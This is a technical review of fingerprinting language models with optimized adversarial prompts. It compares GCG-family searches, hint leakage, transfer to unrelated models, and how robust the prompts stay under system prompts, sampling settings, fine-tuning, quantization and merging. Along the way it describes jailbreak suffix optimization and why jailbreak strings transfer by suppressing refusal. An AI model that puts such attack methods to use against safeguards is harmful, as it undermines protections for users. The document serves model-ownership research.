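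On the same machine, GCG took about 2.5 hours per prompt and ARCA about 3. The difference is hard to attribute to the method because both did a similar amount of work. Each ran for 256 rounds, tried up to 512 single-token swaps per round, and scored them under two templates.

The quality of the software could explain a gap of that size. Ben-Tov and Sharif's own implementation of GCG took about 60 minutes to run 500 steps on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, while a popular existing implementation took 149. Both ran with the same settings on the same type of processor and reached nearly the same average loss.

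The number of trial strings is a fairer measure of how much computation a search takes. Over 256 epochs, Jin and colleagues try up to about 131,000 single swaps, or 262,000 evaluations under two templates. The 1,500-step search of Gubri and colleagues takes 768,000 evaluations, nearly three times as many. Each evaluation takes more computation on a larger model, so a search on one of today's largest models would take far more than these experiments, which used models with about 7 billion weights. The owner also has to run the model with access to its gradients.

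### Faster searches since 2024

Most recent work on prompt search aims at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The underlying problem is nearly the same, since the attacker also fixes the beginning of a reply and searches for a string that makes it likely. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their 14 methods on four models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each method had 45 attempts per model, with a compute limit roughly equal to one original GCG run. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached.

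GCG had an average rank of about 4.5. Two variants ranked better, PAL at about 3 and MAC at about 3.5. PAL changes how the search samples candidates, and MAC combines the current gradient with those of earlier steps. Only PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant. McPAL, which combines the two variants, had the best average rank, but its lead over PAL and MAC was within the margin of error.

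The ranking matters for fingerprints because methods that reached a lower loss also made the models write text closer to the target. However, the targets were affirmative openings such as "Sure, here's how", which chat models readily produce in other contexts. A random number or a wrong answer may be harder to elicit, and the best method for one kind of target may not be the best for another.

One result casts doubt on how much GCG needs its gradient. RAL, which replaces the gradient with random numbers and so shortlists candidates arbitrarily, achieved an average rank of about 5, statistically level with GCG. However, the two methods also differ in other settings, including the number of candidates per step, which was 32 for RAL and 512 for GCG. PAL is the closer comparison because RAL is PAL without the gradient. PAL ranked about two places higher, but it tried 128 candidates per step to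 RAL's 32, so the gradient may not account for the whole difference. The gradient seems to help, but much of the performance comes from measuring each candidate's true loss.

That makes it plausible to replace the gradient with estimates that take less compute. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) skips the backward pass and estimates the gradient from the model's internal state during a forward pass. The rest of GCG stays the same, including the exact measurement of each candidate's loss, so a poor prediction can waste trials without making a bad swap look good. A search without gradients could also remove the need for a shared tokenizer, because the owner could propose changes to the text itself and run each model's own tokenizer on the result.

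Fingerprinting researchers do not appear to have adopted these faster methods. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses GCG to optimize a fixed-length suffix after the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". Optimizing the instruction too weakened detection, even though it gave the search more tokens to change. Wu and colleagues still used GCG in 2026, with a 20-token string and a shortlist of only 64 replacements per position. Ben-Tov and Sharif list many other uses for prompt search, including testing what a model has memorized and recovering the prompt behind a generated image, but they do not list fingerprinting.

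PAL or MAC could probably replace GCG in a fingerprint search with little modification, since they minimize the same loss. They would help most with reference models on which current searches often fail, such as Mistral-7B in the tests by Wu and colleagues. But the jailbreak comparison ranked methods only by their success on the model under attack, so an owner who adopted a faster search would still have to test whether its prompts also elicit the target answer from unrelated models.

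## Keeping other models from giving the answer

GCG optimizes a string only to make the reference model give the target answer, so the same string may also work on other models. A match is then weak evidence of which model replied. The string may contain a hint that other models can also read, such as the target number spelled out in words. Even without a hint, it may disturb many models in the same way and move them all towards the same answer. An owner can remove many hints by restricting the tokens that the search may use. A shared disturbance is harder to prevent, and the owner can detect it only by trying the prompt on other models.

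### Hints in the string

A model asked for random digits is more likely to write 314 if 314 appears in the prompt, so an unrestricted search tends to copy the target into the string. When Gubri and colleagues first ran GCG, the strings contained the target as digits, in words ("thirty-one"), in Roman numerals ("XIV") and in other languages ("quatorze", French for fourteen). Even with digits banned, one string built on Llama-2-7B-chat began "names OP forty sevenones Those XIII digits consisting". Forty-seven and thirteen joined together give the target, 4713, and Guanaco-13B consistently answered with that number.

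The researchers compiled a list of 445 words that can express a number. It includes number words, months and days of the week in six languages, as well as ordinals, prefixes such as "tri", names of shapes, and words that imply a number, such as "dozen", "twins" and "octopus". From this list, they banned 432 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. They also limited the search to ASCII characters, which rules out accented letters and non-Latin scripts.

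To measure each rule's effect, the researchers used it to build 100 prompts with four-digit targets on each reference model, then counted how often other models gave the target. A random four-digit reply would match the target 0.01% of the time.

| Reference model | No filter | Digits banned | Full list banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3.82% | 1.35% | 0.13% |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.96% | 0.62% | 0.00% |
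| Vicuna-7B | 0.83% | 1.41% | 0.00% |

Banning the full list cut the false positive rate on Llama-2-7B-chat's prompts by a factor of about 29. Banning only digits had a mixed effect, and the rate rose for Vicuna-7B. The search may have switched to number words that other models interpret just as easily, but the rise could also be noise, since a handful of bad prompts would explain it. The comparison covers only false positives, so it does not show how many hits on the reference model the search loses because of the filter.

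Some hints remained even with the full list in place. In the strings that Gubri and colleagues print, the one for 8152 contains "eighht", the one for 9275 contains "nineth", and the one for 627 contains "czerwca", a form of the Polish word for June, the sixth month. Polish was not among the six languages. The string for 1499 contains both "xiv" and "nin", although the researchers had banned Roman numerals. The search probably built such words from smaller tokens that were not on the list. If a hint gives another model the first digit of a four-digit target and the model guesses the rest uniformly at random, its chance of a match rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

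A prompt can hint at the target without using any of its words. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used optimized gibberish to make models reproduce chosen texts. Prompts for Wikipedia passages often contained "Wikipedia", "ipedia" or "wiki", although none of these appeared in the passages. Banning the target's own words would not have excluded these related words.

### Building the string from word fragments

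Jin and colleagues could not list every word related to 50 different wrong answers, so they allowed only tokens that form parts of words, such as suffixes, which were meant to give the string little meaning. They also rejected any string that contained the target answer's keyword, such as "north" in the question about the sunrise.

The paper's own example shows how a hint can get past both rules. The paper acknowledges that the string for the sunrise question contains "nort", but the full sequence is "elnorte", Spanish for "the north" without the space, which a ban on one English keyword does not cover.

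The restrictions nevertheless seem to help. Ordinary GCG prompts built on Llama-2-7B for the same questions elicited 16% of the target answers from Phi-2, 14% from Falcon-7B and between 4% and 6% from each of the other six unrelated models. The restricted prompts elicited at most 4% from any of these models. On eight fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, the restricted prompts worked about as well as the GCG prompts, eliciting 40% of the target answers on average, compared with 38%.

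The gap between the fine-tuned and unrelated models matters more than the averages. With restricted prompts, the lowest-scoring fine-tuned model gave 18% of the targets, more than four times the share given by the highest-scoring unrelated model. With GCG prompts, the lowest fine-tuned score was 20% and the highest unrelated score was 16%, a difference of two questions. But the two methods also search differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of word fragments.

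### Hints that people cannot read

Checking that a string contains no recognizable words may give false confidence, because models can extract meaning from text that looks like noise. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took short passages about invented entities and searched for garbled versions that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B could translate back into the original. They then gave the garbled passages to five other models and asked questions about them in plain English.

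Models outside the search answered 80% of the questions correctly from the optimized strings, compared with 98% from the original passages and 54% when the researchers only shuffled the words and inserted special characters. The search had therefore added information to the strings, and these models could use it. On simple arithmetic problems, where picking out a keyword is not enough, they scored 54% with the optimized strings, 88% with the original text and 27% with the shuffled text.

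Llama-3-70B used the garbled text to answer 93% of the questions about invented entities, while the smaller Llama-3-8B answered 63%. If this pattern holds more widely, more capable models could use hints that the models of 2024 could not, and an owner would have to retest old prompts as new models appear.

This experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens with fingerprint prompts. Duan and colleagues used two models to search for strings that preserve meaning, whereas an owner searches for a string that gets a particular reply from one model. But their result agrees with that of Melamed and McCabe (2023). In *Prompts have evil twins*, they replaced ordinary prompts with unintelligible ones that had a similar effect on a model, and found that the replacements also worked on other models.

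### What an average hides

Gubri and colleagues tested their filtered prompts on ten models: the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama-2-chat, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1. Every model replied ten times to each of the 100 prompts in a set.

| Prompts built on | Digits | Average hit rate of the other nine models | Highest hit rate of another model |
|---|---|---|---|
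| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 0.49% | 4.0% (Guanaco-7B) |
| Guanaco-7B | 3 | 0.02% | 0.1% (GPT-4 and Claude Instant) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3 | 0.53% | 2.1% (Guanaco-7B) |
| Vicuna-7B | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 | 0.12% | 1.0% (Guanaco-7B) |

The averages, calculated here from the rates for individual models, are lower than the summary rates of 0.83% and 0.20% that the researchers report for Llama-2-7B-chat, and it is unclear why. Either way, a few models produce most of the errors. For the four-digit prompts built on Llama-2-7B-chat, Guanaco-7B produces ten of the eleven false hits, and its rate of 1.0% is eight times the average.

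The errors are probably also concentrated in a few prompts. Guanaco-7B's hit counts on its own prompts are all multiples of ten, which suggests that it gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Its ten false hits therefore most likely came from a single prompt that produced the target answer in all ten attempts. An owner who used that prompt would get a false hit from Guanaco-7B every time, so repeating the question would not expose the mistake.

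A plausible explanation for the highest rate in the table is that Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B are both fine-tuned versions of Meta's first LLaMA model, so they share most of what they learned. A match between them would hardly count as an error in a lineage check, but an identity check has to tell such models apart. The prompts still did so in at least 96% of cases.

The prompts distinguished even better between different sizes of the same model. None of the three 13B models gave a target answer in response to prompts of any length optimized on its 7B counterpart. The two sizes of Vicuna were trained on the same conversations, so shared training data alone was not enough to make the prompts transfer.

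### Models from the same developer

Wrong answers to easy questions work less well as targets for telling related models apart. Jin and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B gave the target answer 10% of the time with prompts built on Llama-2-7B, more than twice the rate of any unrelated model. With ordinary GCG prompts, it did so 34% of the time. The 13B model cannot be a fine-tuned copy of the 7B one, because they have different numbers of weights. Its target answers must come from similarities in how Meta made the two models, such as their data and training methods, or from hints in the prompts.

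The overlap was much larger between two versions of Mistral-7B. Version 0.2 gave the target answer to 70% of the prompts built on version 0.1, while the eight known derivatives of version 0.1 did so for between 14% and 32%. Jin and colleagues treat version 0.2 as a separate model and attribute the result to similar data, structure or training. But similarities of that kind raised the rate for Llama-2-13B only to 10%. It seems at least as likely that Mistral made version 0.2 by training version 0.1 further, in which case the result would be a correct detection of a descendant.

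CodeLlama-7B, by contrast, reputedly started from Llama 2 but gave the target answer to only 6% of the questions, one question more than the highest-scoring unrelated model. Meta had trained it on more than 500 billion further tokens. A high hit rate therefore shows that two models respond similarly to unusual input, but not why, since a close relative can respond similarly without being a copy and a descendant can stop doing so.

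Jin and colleagues argue that closely related models do not undermine the method in practice, because only the original owner can train such a similar model. A suspect model that resembles Mistral-7B this strongly is therefore either Mistral's own or built on Mistral's work. This argument is reasonable for companies that keep their data and methods secret. It is weaker for a developer such as the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and code of its OLMo models, so others can repeat the process without copying any weights. It also does not help an owner who needs to know which version a service is running, for instance because two versions have different licences.

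### Why some strings spread

Strings made for jailbreaking often work on models that weren't used in the search. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that the strings that transferred best were mainly those that pushed a model's internal state strongly away from the pattern that accompanies a refusal. All safety-trained models refuse some requests, so a push against refusal can have a similar effect on many of them. Models probably share no such mechanism for producing an arbitrary number such as 4713, which would explain why a method invented for transferable jailbreaks can also produce fingerprints specific to one model.

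The way the original jailbreak strings were optimized also helped them transfer to other models. Zou and colleagues optimized them on several models together and targeted only a compliant opening to the response. Gubri and colleagues optimize on one model and require an exact number. They believe a longer search also makes a string more specific to that model, but this remains untested because their ablation varied the filter, not the number of search steps.

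The multiple-choice prompts of Wu and colleagues are only indirect evidence that stronger prompts transfer more to other models. Wu and colleagues grouped finished prompts by strength, so they compared different questions rather than early and late versions of the same string. Their measure of strength, Γ, is also the smaller of two quantities: how unlikely the target letter was without the string, and how likely it became with it. The strongest prompts may therefore differ in their questions as well as their strings.

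Their analysis shows what the disagreement depends on. Without the string, the reference model's log-odds for the target are at most −Γ. Suppose that an unrelated model's log-odds with the string are higher than that by at most ε. The probability that it gives the target is then

p ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(Γ − ε)).

A stronger prompt lowers this limit if ε stays fixed, but the limit rises if ε grows faster than Γ because the string increasingly disturbs other models too. For prompts built on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, ε was below about 4 in 90% of the combinations of prompt and unrelated model. With ε = 4, the limit is 73% at Γ = 3 and 27% at Γ = 5. But ε is defined as the measured gap, so the formula cannot predict whether ε will grow during a search. To find out, an owner could save the string at several stages of one search and test each version on unrelated models. Neither team reports having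 done this.

Another set of experiments suggests that the source of a prompt's strength matters. In *SRAF*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined the questions of Jin and colleagues with GCG strings optimized on Llama-2-7B, and tested the resulting prompts on nine models outside the Llama 2 family.

| How the strings were built | Hit rate of Llama-2-7B | Average hit rate of unrelated models | Highest hit rate of an unrelated model |
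|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens, one model | 54% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 64 tokens, one model | 78% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 64 tokens, several chat templates | 90% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 64 tokens, two templates and a pruned copy of the model | 98% | 3.5% | 8% |

Doubling the number of tokens made the prompts much more effective on the intended model without making other models give the target answer more often. Joint optimization made the prompts more effective still, but other models then gave the target answer more often. The rate was highest on Qwen2.5-7B, though still small at 8%, or four questions out of 50. Wang and colleagues had expected joint optimization to reduce these false hits. A prompt that has to work on several versions of a model may rely less on the peculiarities of any one version, and so have more effect on unrelated models.

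In a control experiment, the same researchers optimized strings on Llama-2-7B together with an unrelated model, EvoLLM. Llama-2-7B then gave only 2% of the target answers. This fits the idea that few strings force the same wrong answer from two independently trained models, even when the strings are optimized on both. The search could also have failed because the models' tokenizers didn't match.

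### Results on newer models

Neither of the 2024 methods has been as specific in every later test as it was originally. The random-digit prompts that Wu and colleagues built on Llama-3-8B often elicited the target from unrelated models, unlike those built on their other three reference models. Six of the nine unrelated models gave the target at least 20% of the time, and Vicuna-13B gave it 56% of the time. Some actual descendants of Llama-3-8B gave it less often, including an Italian version at 10%.

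Wu and colleagues do not explain why Llama-3-8B was the exception, but the strings seem more likely to have hinted at the target than to have disturbed models in general. All five unrelated base models, which have no chat training and continue the text they receive, gave the target in 20% to 33% of replies. Three of the four chat models never did. Base models often repeat material from their prompts, so we would expect this pattern if the strings contained the numbers in some form. One possible cause is that Llama 3 has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits, while Llama 2 splits every number into digits. A list of banned tokens written for Llama 2 could therefore let multi-digit numbers through.

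The wrong-answer method also did worse than in the original test. Across the four newer reference models, the highest rate at which an unrelated model gave the target answer was between 10% and 16%, up from 4%. The worst case was the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, which gave the target answer for 20% of its own prompts, while Microsoft's Phi-3-small gave it for 16% of them. Wu and colleagues tried half as many replacements per position as the original test did, which may have produced weaker prompts, but a less thorough search does not obviously explain more false hits.

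In a smaller test through OpenRouter, the random-digit prompts again worked on only one model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 45% of the target answers, while Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 3 gave none. With wrong-answer prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B each gave 10%, so those prompts did not distinguish between the two models. These are all fairly small open models. The only large commercial models in any of these specificity tests are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, all several generations old.

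### Screening the prompts

Gubri and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a contrastive search that would reward a string for making the reference model give the target and penalize it when other models come close to doing so. A simpler option is to try the finished prompts on several unrelated models and discard any prompt that makes any of them give the target. If Guanaco-7B's ten false hits did come from a single prompt, discarding that one prompt in 100 would have removed almost all the false hits in the four-digit test.

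Screening protects only against models that resemble those on the panel. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Phi-2 and Falcon-7B gave the most false hits with GCG prompts. Without those two models, the highest reported rate would have been 6% instead of 16%. Wang and colleagues used neither model. Phi-3-small later had the highest rate among unrelated models for three of the four reference models that Wu and colleagues tested with wrong-answer prompts. Microsoft's Phi models may therefore be unusually easy to mislead and worth including on any panel.

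A panel can also provide far fewer independent checks than its size suggests, because variants of the same foundation model are likely to respond similarly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) compares the random-digit method with others on a benchmark of 149 models, but these come from only seven foundation models. For a lineage check, the owner must also leave the reference model's own descendants off the panel, since discarding every prompt that works on them would remove the signal the check depends on.

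## How deployment settings and fine-tuning weaken the signal

A prompt is useless if the reference model stops giving the target answer once a company deploys the model, even if no unrelated model gives that answer. The owner searches for the prompt using one set of weights and one or two chat templates, but a deployed service can change the weights, the template and the sampling settings. Because searching on one set of weights does nothing to make the prompt work on altered ones, later methods search over several versions of the model or combine many weak signals.

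Whether a prompt still elicits the target answer under new deployment settings or after fine-tuning depends largely on its margin, the amount by which the target token's score exceeds that of the strongest alternative. A new system prompt or fine-tuning changes the margin. A higher temperature does not, but it makes the model more likely to sample a different token when the margin is small.

### Temperature and nucleus sampling

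Wu and colleagues give a formula for the effect of temperature. Suppose a model must choose one of K permitted tokens, and the target leads each of the others by at least m points. The model then picks the target with probability

p ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−m/T)).

For one digit out of ten and a margin of 5 points, the minimum is 99.8% at T = 0.6, 94% at T = 1 and 58% at T = 2. A four-digit target needs four such choices in a row, so its minimum is 99% at T = 0.6, 79% at T = 1 and 11% at T = 2. The formula leaves out the chance that the model writes something other than a digit.

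Gubri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the temperature of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0 to 2, using four-digit targets. At temperatures below 1, the model gave the target at least 81% of the time. The rate fell at higher temperatures, and at 2, 35.2% of the model's replies contained no valid four-digit number. A service could therefore defeat the test by raising the temperature, but this would make its product much worse.

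Many services also use nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold called top-p. If top-p is 0.9 and one digit has a probability of 94%, only that digit remains, so the model always writes it. This helps explain why the hit rate stayed at 90% or more when Gubri and colleagues varied top-p.

They did not test the repeat penalty, which Xu and colleagues list among the settings that outsiders often cannot control. The penalty makes a token less likely if it has already appeared, so it could stop a prompt from eliciting a target such as 9901, which repeats a digit.

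Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, measuring AUC, the chance that a derived model outscores an unrelated one. With single-letter prompts, AUC stayed above 0.91 at every temperature tested and close to 1 at every top-p. Random-digit and wrong-answer prompts had lower or less stable AUCs. AUC depends only on how the models rank, though, so it can stay high even when the hit rate falls sharply.

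### System prompts and chat templates

System prompts weaken the signal more than ordinary sampling settings do. Gubri and colleagues tested prompts optimized for four-digit answers on Llama-2-7B-chat under nine system prompts. Three were general-purpose, including Meta's default for the model, and six set up a specialized assistant, such as a Shakespearean writer, a hiking guide or a tax adviser. The optimized prompts identified the model fairly well under some system prompts but failed under others, which the researchers left as an open problem.

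Two of the specialized system prompts forbid the target answer. One instructs the tax adviser to reply to any question not about tax with "I can only help with any tax-related questions you may have". The other tells an Xbox support agent not to answer questions unrelated to Xbox. A model that obeys will not give a number, whatever string follows the request, so the owner learns nothing about which model is running. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists refusal policies and gradual changes to the model among the things that disturb this kind of fingerprint.

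Xu and colleagues point out that a service that looks up documents may also append passages from its memory or an outside collection to the user's message, which can interfere with the fingerprint. The owner cannot see these passages, and they may differ from one query to the next.

Jin and colleagues tested a milder change, switching the chat template. They optimized their wrong-answer prompts on two templates, then tried them on Llama-2-7B under four new ones, and the hit rate stayed between 92% and 98%. The hit rate of ARCA strings, which were optimized on one template, fell from 94% to between 54% and 70% under the new templates. GCG strings optimized on two templates still scored between 90% and 96%, so most of the stability probably comes from optimizing on a second template rather than from Jin and colleagues' search method.

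These results look much better than those of Gubri and colleagues, but the tests were easier. The templates that Jin and colleagues print contain only a sentence or two of general description, such as "A chat between a human and a helpful, respectful, and honest AI". None resembles the tax adviser's instructions, which run to several paragraphs. Optimizing a prompt with two templates may be enough to keep it working with a third template of the same kind, but not with a long list of rules about what the model is allowed to discuss.

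### A trial through a commercial service

In the tests above, researchers ran the models themselves and changed one setting at a time. Wu and colleagues did not have that control in their OpenRouter trial, which used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model. The second column of the table gives the hit rates from their local tests of the base version, Llama-3-8B.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B, local | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, OpenRouter | Qwen3-8B, OpenRouter | Gemma 3 12B, OpenRouter | Gemma 3 4B, OpenRouter |
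|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 99% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong answers | 52% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Single letters | 65% | 29.4% | 0% | 11.8% | 6.3% |

All three methods did much worse through OpenRouter. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they built the prompts on the base or the instruction-tuned version. If they used the base version, the suspect was a fine-tuned descendant, and the loss may have little to do with the service. In their local tests, 13 models derived from Llama-3-8B gave an average of 52% of the random-digit targets, 18% of the wrong answers and 45% of the letters. The OpenRouter rates are lower than all three averages, but not by much for random digits.

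If they instead built the prompts on the instruction-tuned version, the service must have caused the loss. It may have added a system prompt, used a different temperature or run a quantized copy. The serving software can also affect replies, even when the weights are identical. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies this software from a model's outputs with about 99.7% accuracy, even when the model has an application-specific system prompt. Accuracy dropped substantially when the method's training data was generated at a different temperature than the service used. The differences caused by serving software probably come from rounding, which should matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, so they seem unlikely to halve a hit rate on their own.

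The letter result is weaker than it looks. Llama's 29.4% rate corresponds to 5 hits in 17, and the two Gemma rates to 2 in 17 and 1 in 16, so the researchers seem to have left out some of the 20 prompts. Their rule counts invalid replies as misses, so if Llama's three missing replies were invalid, its rate should be 25%, the rate expected from random guessing. Even with 17 prompts, random guessing would produce five or more hits about 43% of the time.

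Wu and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 for both the letters and the random digits. With one reference model and three others, an AUC of 1.00 means only that the reference model scored highest, which would happen by chance one time in four. The random-digit result is still good evidence, because a guesser would almost never match a four-digit number, let alone 45% of the time. The trial shows that these prompts can work through a commercial service, but one reference model on one marketplace is too small a sample to estimate how often they would.

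### What fine-tuning does to a prompt

Fine-tuning usually leaves common knowledge intact. A model trained on thousands of sentences about the sunrise will still answer that the sun rises in the east after a company fine-tunes it on medical questions. Its response to an optimized string is easier to change, because neither the original training nor the fine-tuning contained the string. Training on helpful answers may also make the model more likely to ignore the string and answer the question correctly.

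Wu and colleagues express the loss in log-odds. If the reference model's log-odds for the target are at least Γ, and those of a derived model are lower by at most ε, the derived model gives the target with probability

p ≥ 1 / (1 + e^(−(Γ − ε))).

For the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, ε was below about 3 in 90% of the combinations of prompt and derived model. A prompt with Γ = 3 works at least 95% of the time on the reference model, and one with Γ = 5 at least 99%. After a loss of 3, the guaranteed rates fall to 50% and 88%. Repeated trials on the reference model would hardly distinguish the two prompts, so an owner who wants a prompt to survive fine-tuning should check the probabilities as well as the replies. But the strongest letter prompts also elicited the target answer from unrelated models more often.

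Jin and colleagues tested their prompts on eight popular fine-tuned versions of each of two reference models, including versions adapted to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, medicine and programming.

| Derived from Llama-2-7B | Hit rate | Derived from Mistral-7B v0.1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 58% | OpenHermes 2.5 | 32% |
| Meditron-7B | 46% | Code-Mistral-7B | 28% |
| ELYZA Japanese | 42% | Hyperion 2.0 | 28% |
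| Llama-2-7B Spanish | 42% | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | 28% |
| Asclepius-7B | 38% | Hermes 2 Pro | 22% |
| Llama2-Chinese-7B-Chat | 36% | Dolphin 2.2.1 | 20% |
| Orca-2-7B | 36% | Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 18% | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 14% |

Unrelated models gave at most 4% of the targets, so every derived model scored higher than every unrelated one. Starling is a fine-tuned version of OpenChat 3.5, which is itself a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and it still gave ten of the 50 targets. The evidence is weaker for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which gave seven targets, compared with two for the highest-scoring unrelated model.

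The lowest score in each column belongs to the developer's own chat model. Jin and colleagues suggest that Meta and Mistral had the resources for much heavier fine-tuning than anyone else. These low scores are inconvenient for an owner, because companies that want a ready-made chatbot will probably start from the official chat version. However, the owner also has that version's weights and can use them to build a second set of prompts.

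### How quickly the hit rate falls

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B themselves and tested it at intervals to see how the signal weakens during training. They used QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They applied it to as many layers as possible, with a fairly high learning rate, to change the model a lot. They trained on 240,000 examples of instructions and answers from OpenHermes-2.5, formatted in a chat template that the prompt search had not used.

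The hit rate fell from 96% to 62% after 800 training examples. It kept falling, though more slowly after the first 40,000, and reached a low of 24%, still six times the highest rate of any unrelated model. Jin and colleagues conclude that erasing the fingerprint would take far more training and considerable computing power.

The early drop may occur because Llama-2-7B is a base model. A few hundred examples can be enough to turn it into an assistant that answers questions, which is a large change in behaviour, and later examples mostly refine that behaviour. If so, prompts built on a model that is already an assistant might lose less at the start, but the experiment did not test this. It was also a single run on one dataset, and the researchers counted hits by looking for a keyword in the first sentence.

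The curve also covers only a small part of the possible range of further training. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the run used about 120 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the further training that left CodeLlama with a hit rate of 6%. Composer 2, which also went through heavy further training, may be closer to CodeLlama than to any point on the curve.

The number of fine-tuning examples alone does not determine how much of the signal is lost. *CTCC* (2025), a paper about an implanted fingerprint, retested the wrong-answer prompts on models that its researchers had fine-tuned with LoRA, the method on which QLoRA is based. Llama 2 still gave 74% of the target answers after two passes through 15,000 examples from the Dolly dataset, and 100% after one pass through 52,000 from Alpaca. Jin and colleagues had included Alpaca's template in their prompt search, which may have raised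 the Alpaca result. Mistral-7B v0.3 still gave between 65% and 77%, depending on the dataset. Most of these rates are well above those of the popular models in the table, whose developers generally had more reason to change the models.

Later tests on public models showed that the clear gap between derived and unrelated models seen in 2024 does not hold for every reference model. Wu and colleagues built wrong-answer prompts on Llama-3-8B with a less thorough search, and its 13 derivatives gave between 2% and 38% of the target answers. Eight of the 13 scored no higher than one unrelated model, which gave 16%. Of 16 models derived from Mistral-7B v0.3, one fine-tuned for programming gave none of the target answers.

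### Quantization, pruning and merging

Quantization weakens the signal less than the other common changes to the weights. In the *CTCC* retest, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 did not change the hit rate. With 4 bits, the hit rate fell from 100% to 90% on Llama 2 and from 92% to 73% on Mistral-7B. A service that runs a quantized copy to save money would usually still give most of the target answers.

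Pruning can weaken the signal far more. After the researchers removed 10% of Llama 2, the hit rate was 32% when they chose the parts at random and 2% when they used the Taylor method, which estimates how much each part matters to the model's output. But the effect depends heavily on how developers prune the model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a public version of Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 with half its weights pruned individually gave 40% of the wrong-answer targets, compared with 66% for the base model.

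*CTCC* tested merging by combining Llama 2 with WizardMath-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The wrong-answer prompts generally held up better than two older kinds of implanted fingerprint, though all of them weakened as Llama 2's share of the merged model shrank. Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of Qwen3-1.7B Base and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B in varying proportions. The AUC of the letter prompts stayed at 1.00, but the AUC of the random-digit prompts fell to chance. This was an easy case for a lineage check, because the instruction-tuned model descends from the base model. A merge with an unrelated model of the same shape would be a harder test.

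### Why fragility helps one check and ruins the other

When fine-tuning destroys the response, it helps an identity check, which has to reject fine-tuned descendants, but defeats a lineage check, which has to recognize them. The random-digit method is designed to check identity, and tests on derived models by Wu and colleagues show how this fragility affects it when it is used to check lineage.

| Reference model | Hit rate of reference model | Hit rates of derived models | Highest hit rate of an unrelated model |
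|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 92% | 0% to 61% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 25% | 0% to 17% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 9% to 100% | 56% |

In an identity check for Qwen3-1.7B Instruct, an owner could set the passing score at 80% and correctly reject all nine derived models. The same prompts would work poorly as a lineage check, because the typical derived model gave only 2% of the targets. Lineage would be even harder to detect with Mistral-7B, where 15 of the 16 derived models gave none and so could not be told apart from unrelated models. A 25% hit rate on the reference model itself is inconveniently low for either check.

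A model's owner cannot count on fine-tuning to stop the model from giving the target answers. Dolphin 2.9.1, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, gave every target answer, one percentage point more than the reference model, so an identity check would have wrongly identified it as Llama-3-8B. Among the models derived from Qwen3-1.7B Base, one that had gone through reinforcement learning also gave every target answer. How many target answers a derived model still gives depends on what the later training changed, which the owner of the reference model does not control.

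Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, tested the random-digit method on suspects that included models with new system prompts, retrieved documents or reworded inputs, as well as fine-tuned, merged and quantized copies. The AUC was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B. With false accusations limited to 3%, the method detected 74% of the suspects derived from Llama, 69% of those from Mistral and 51% of those from Qwen. It did better on Llama than the researchers' own method, so they had no obvious reason to overstate its results. These figures are higher than some of those above partly because the derived models here include some with only a new system prompt or retrieved document, which leaves the weights unchanged.

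Prompts used for an identity check should survive a new system prompt but fail after fine-tuning, yet both changes shift the same scores, and their effects can be similar in size. The hit rate of ARCA's strings fell by 24 to 40 percentage points when Jin and colleagues changed the template, and the hit rate of their own prompts fell by 34 points after fine-tuning on 800 examples. An owner who sees a similar drop cannot tell from that alone whether the service has changed the system prompt or fine-tuned the model.

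### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the service may hide it from the user. This undermines the search itself. The owner can no longer read off the target's probability directly after the prompt, because the probability of the final answer is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning r:

p(t | q, s) = Σᵣ p(r | q, s) · p(t | q, s, r).

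There are far too many possible reasoning chains to sum over, and each forward pass covers only one. The optimized string also affects the answer less directly, because thousands of tokens may separate the two. A small change early in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion, and the model may classify part of the request as gibberish and disregard it.

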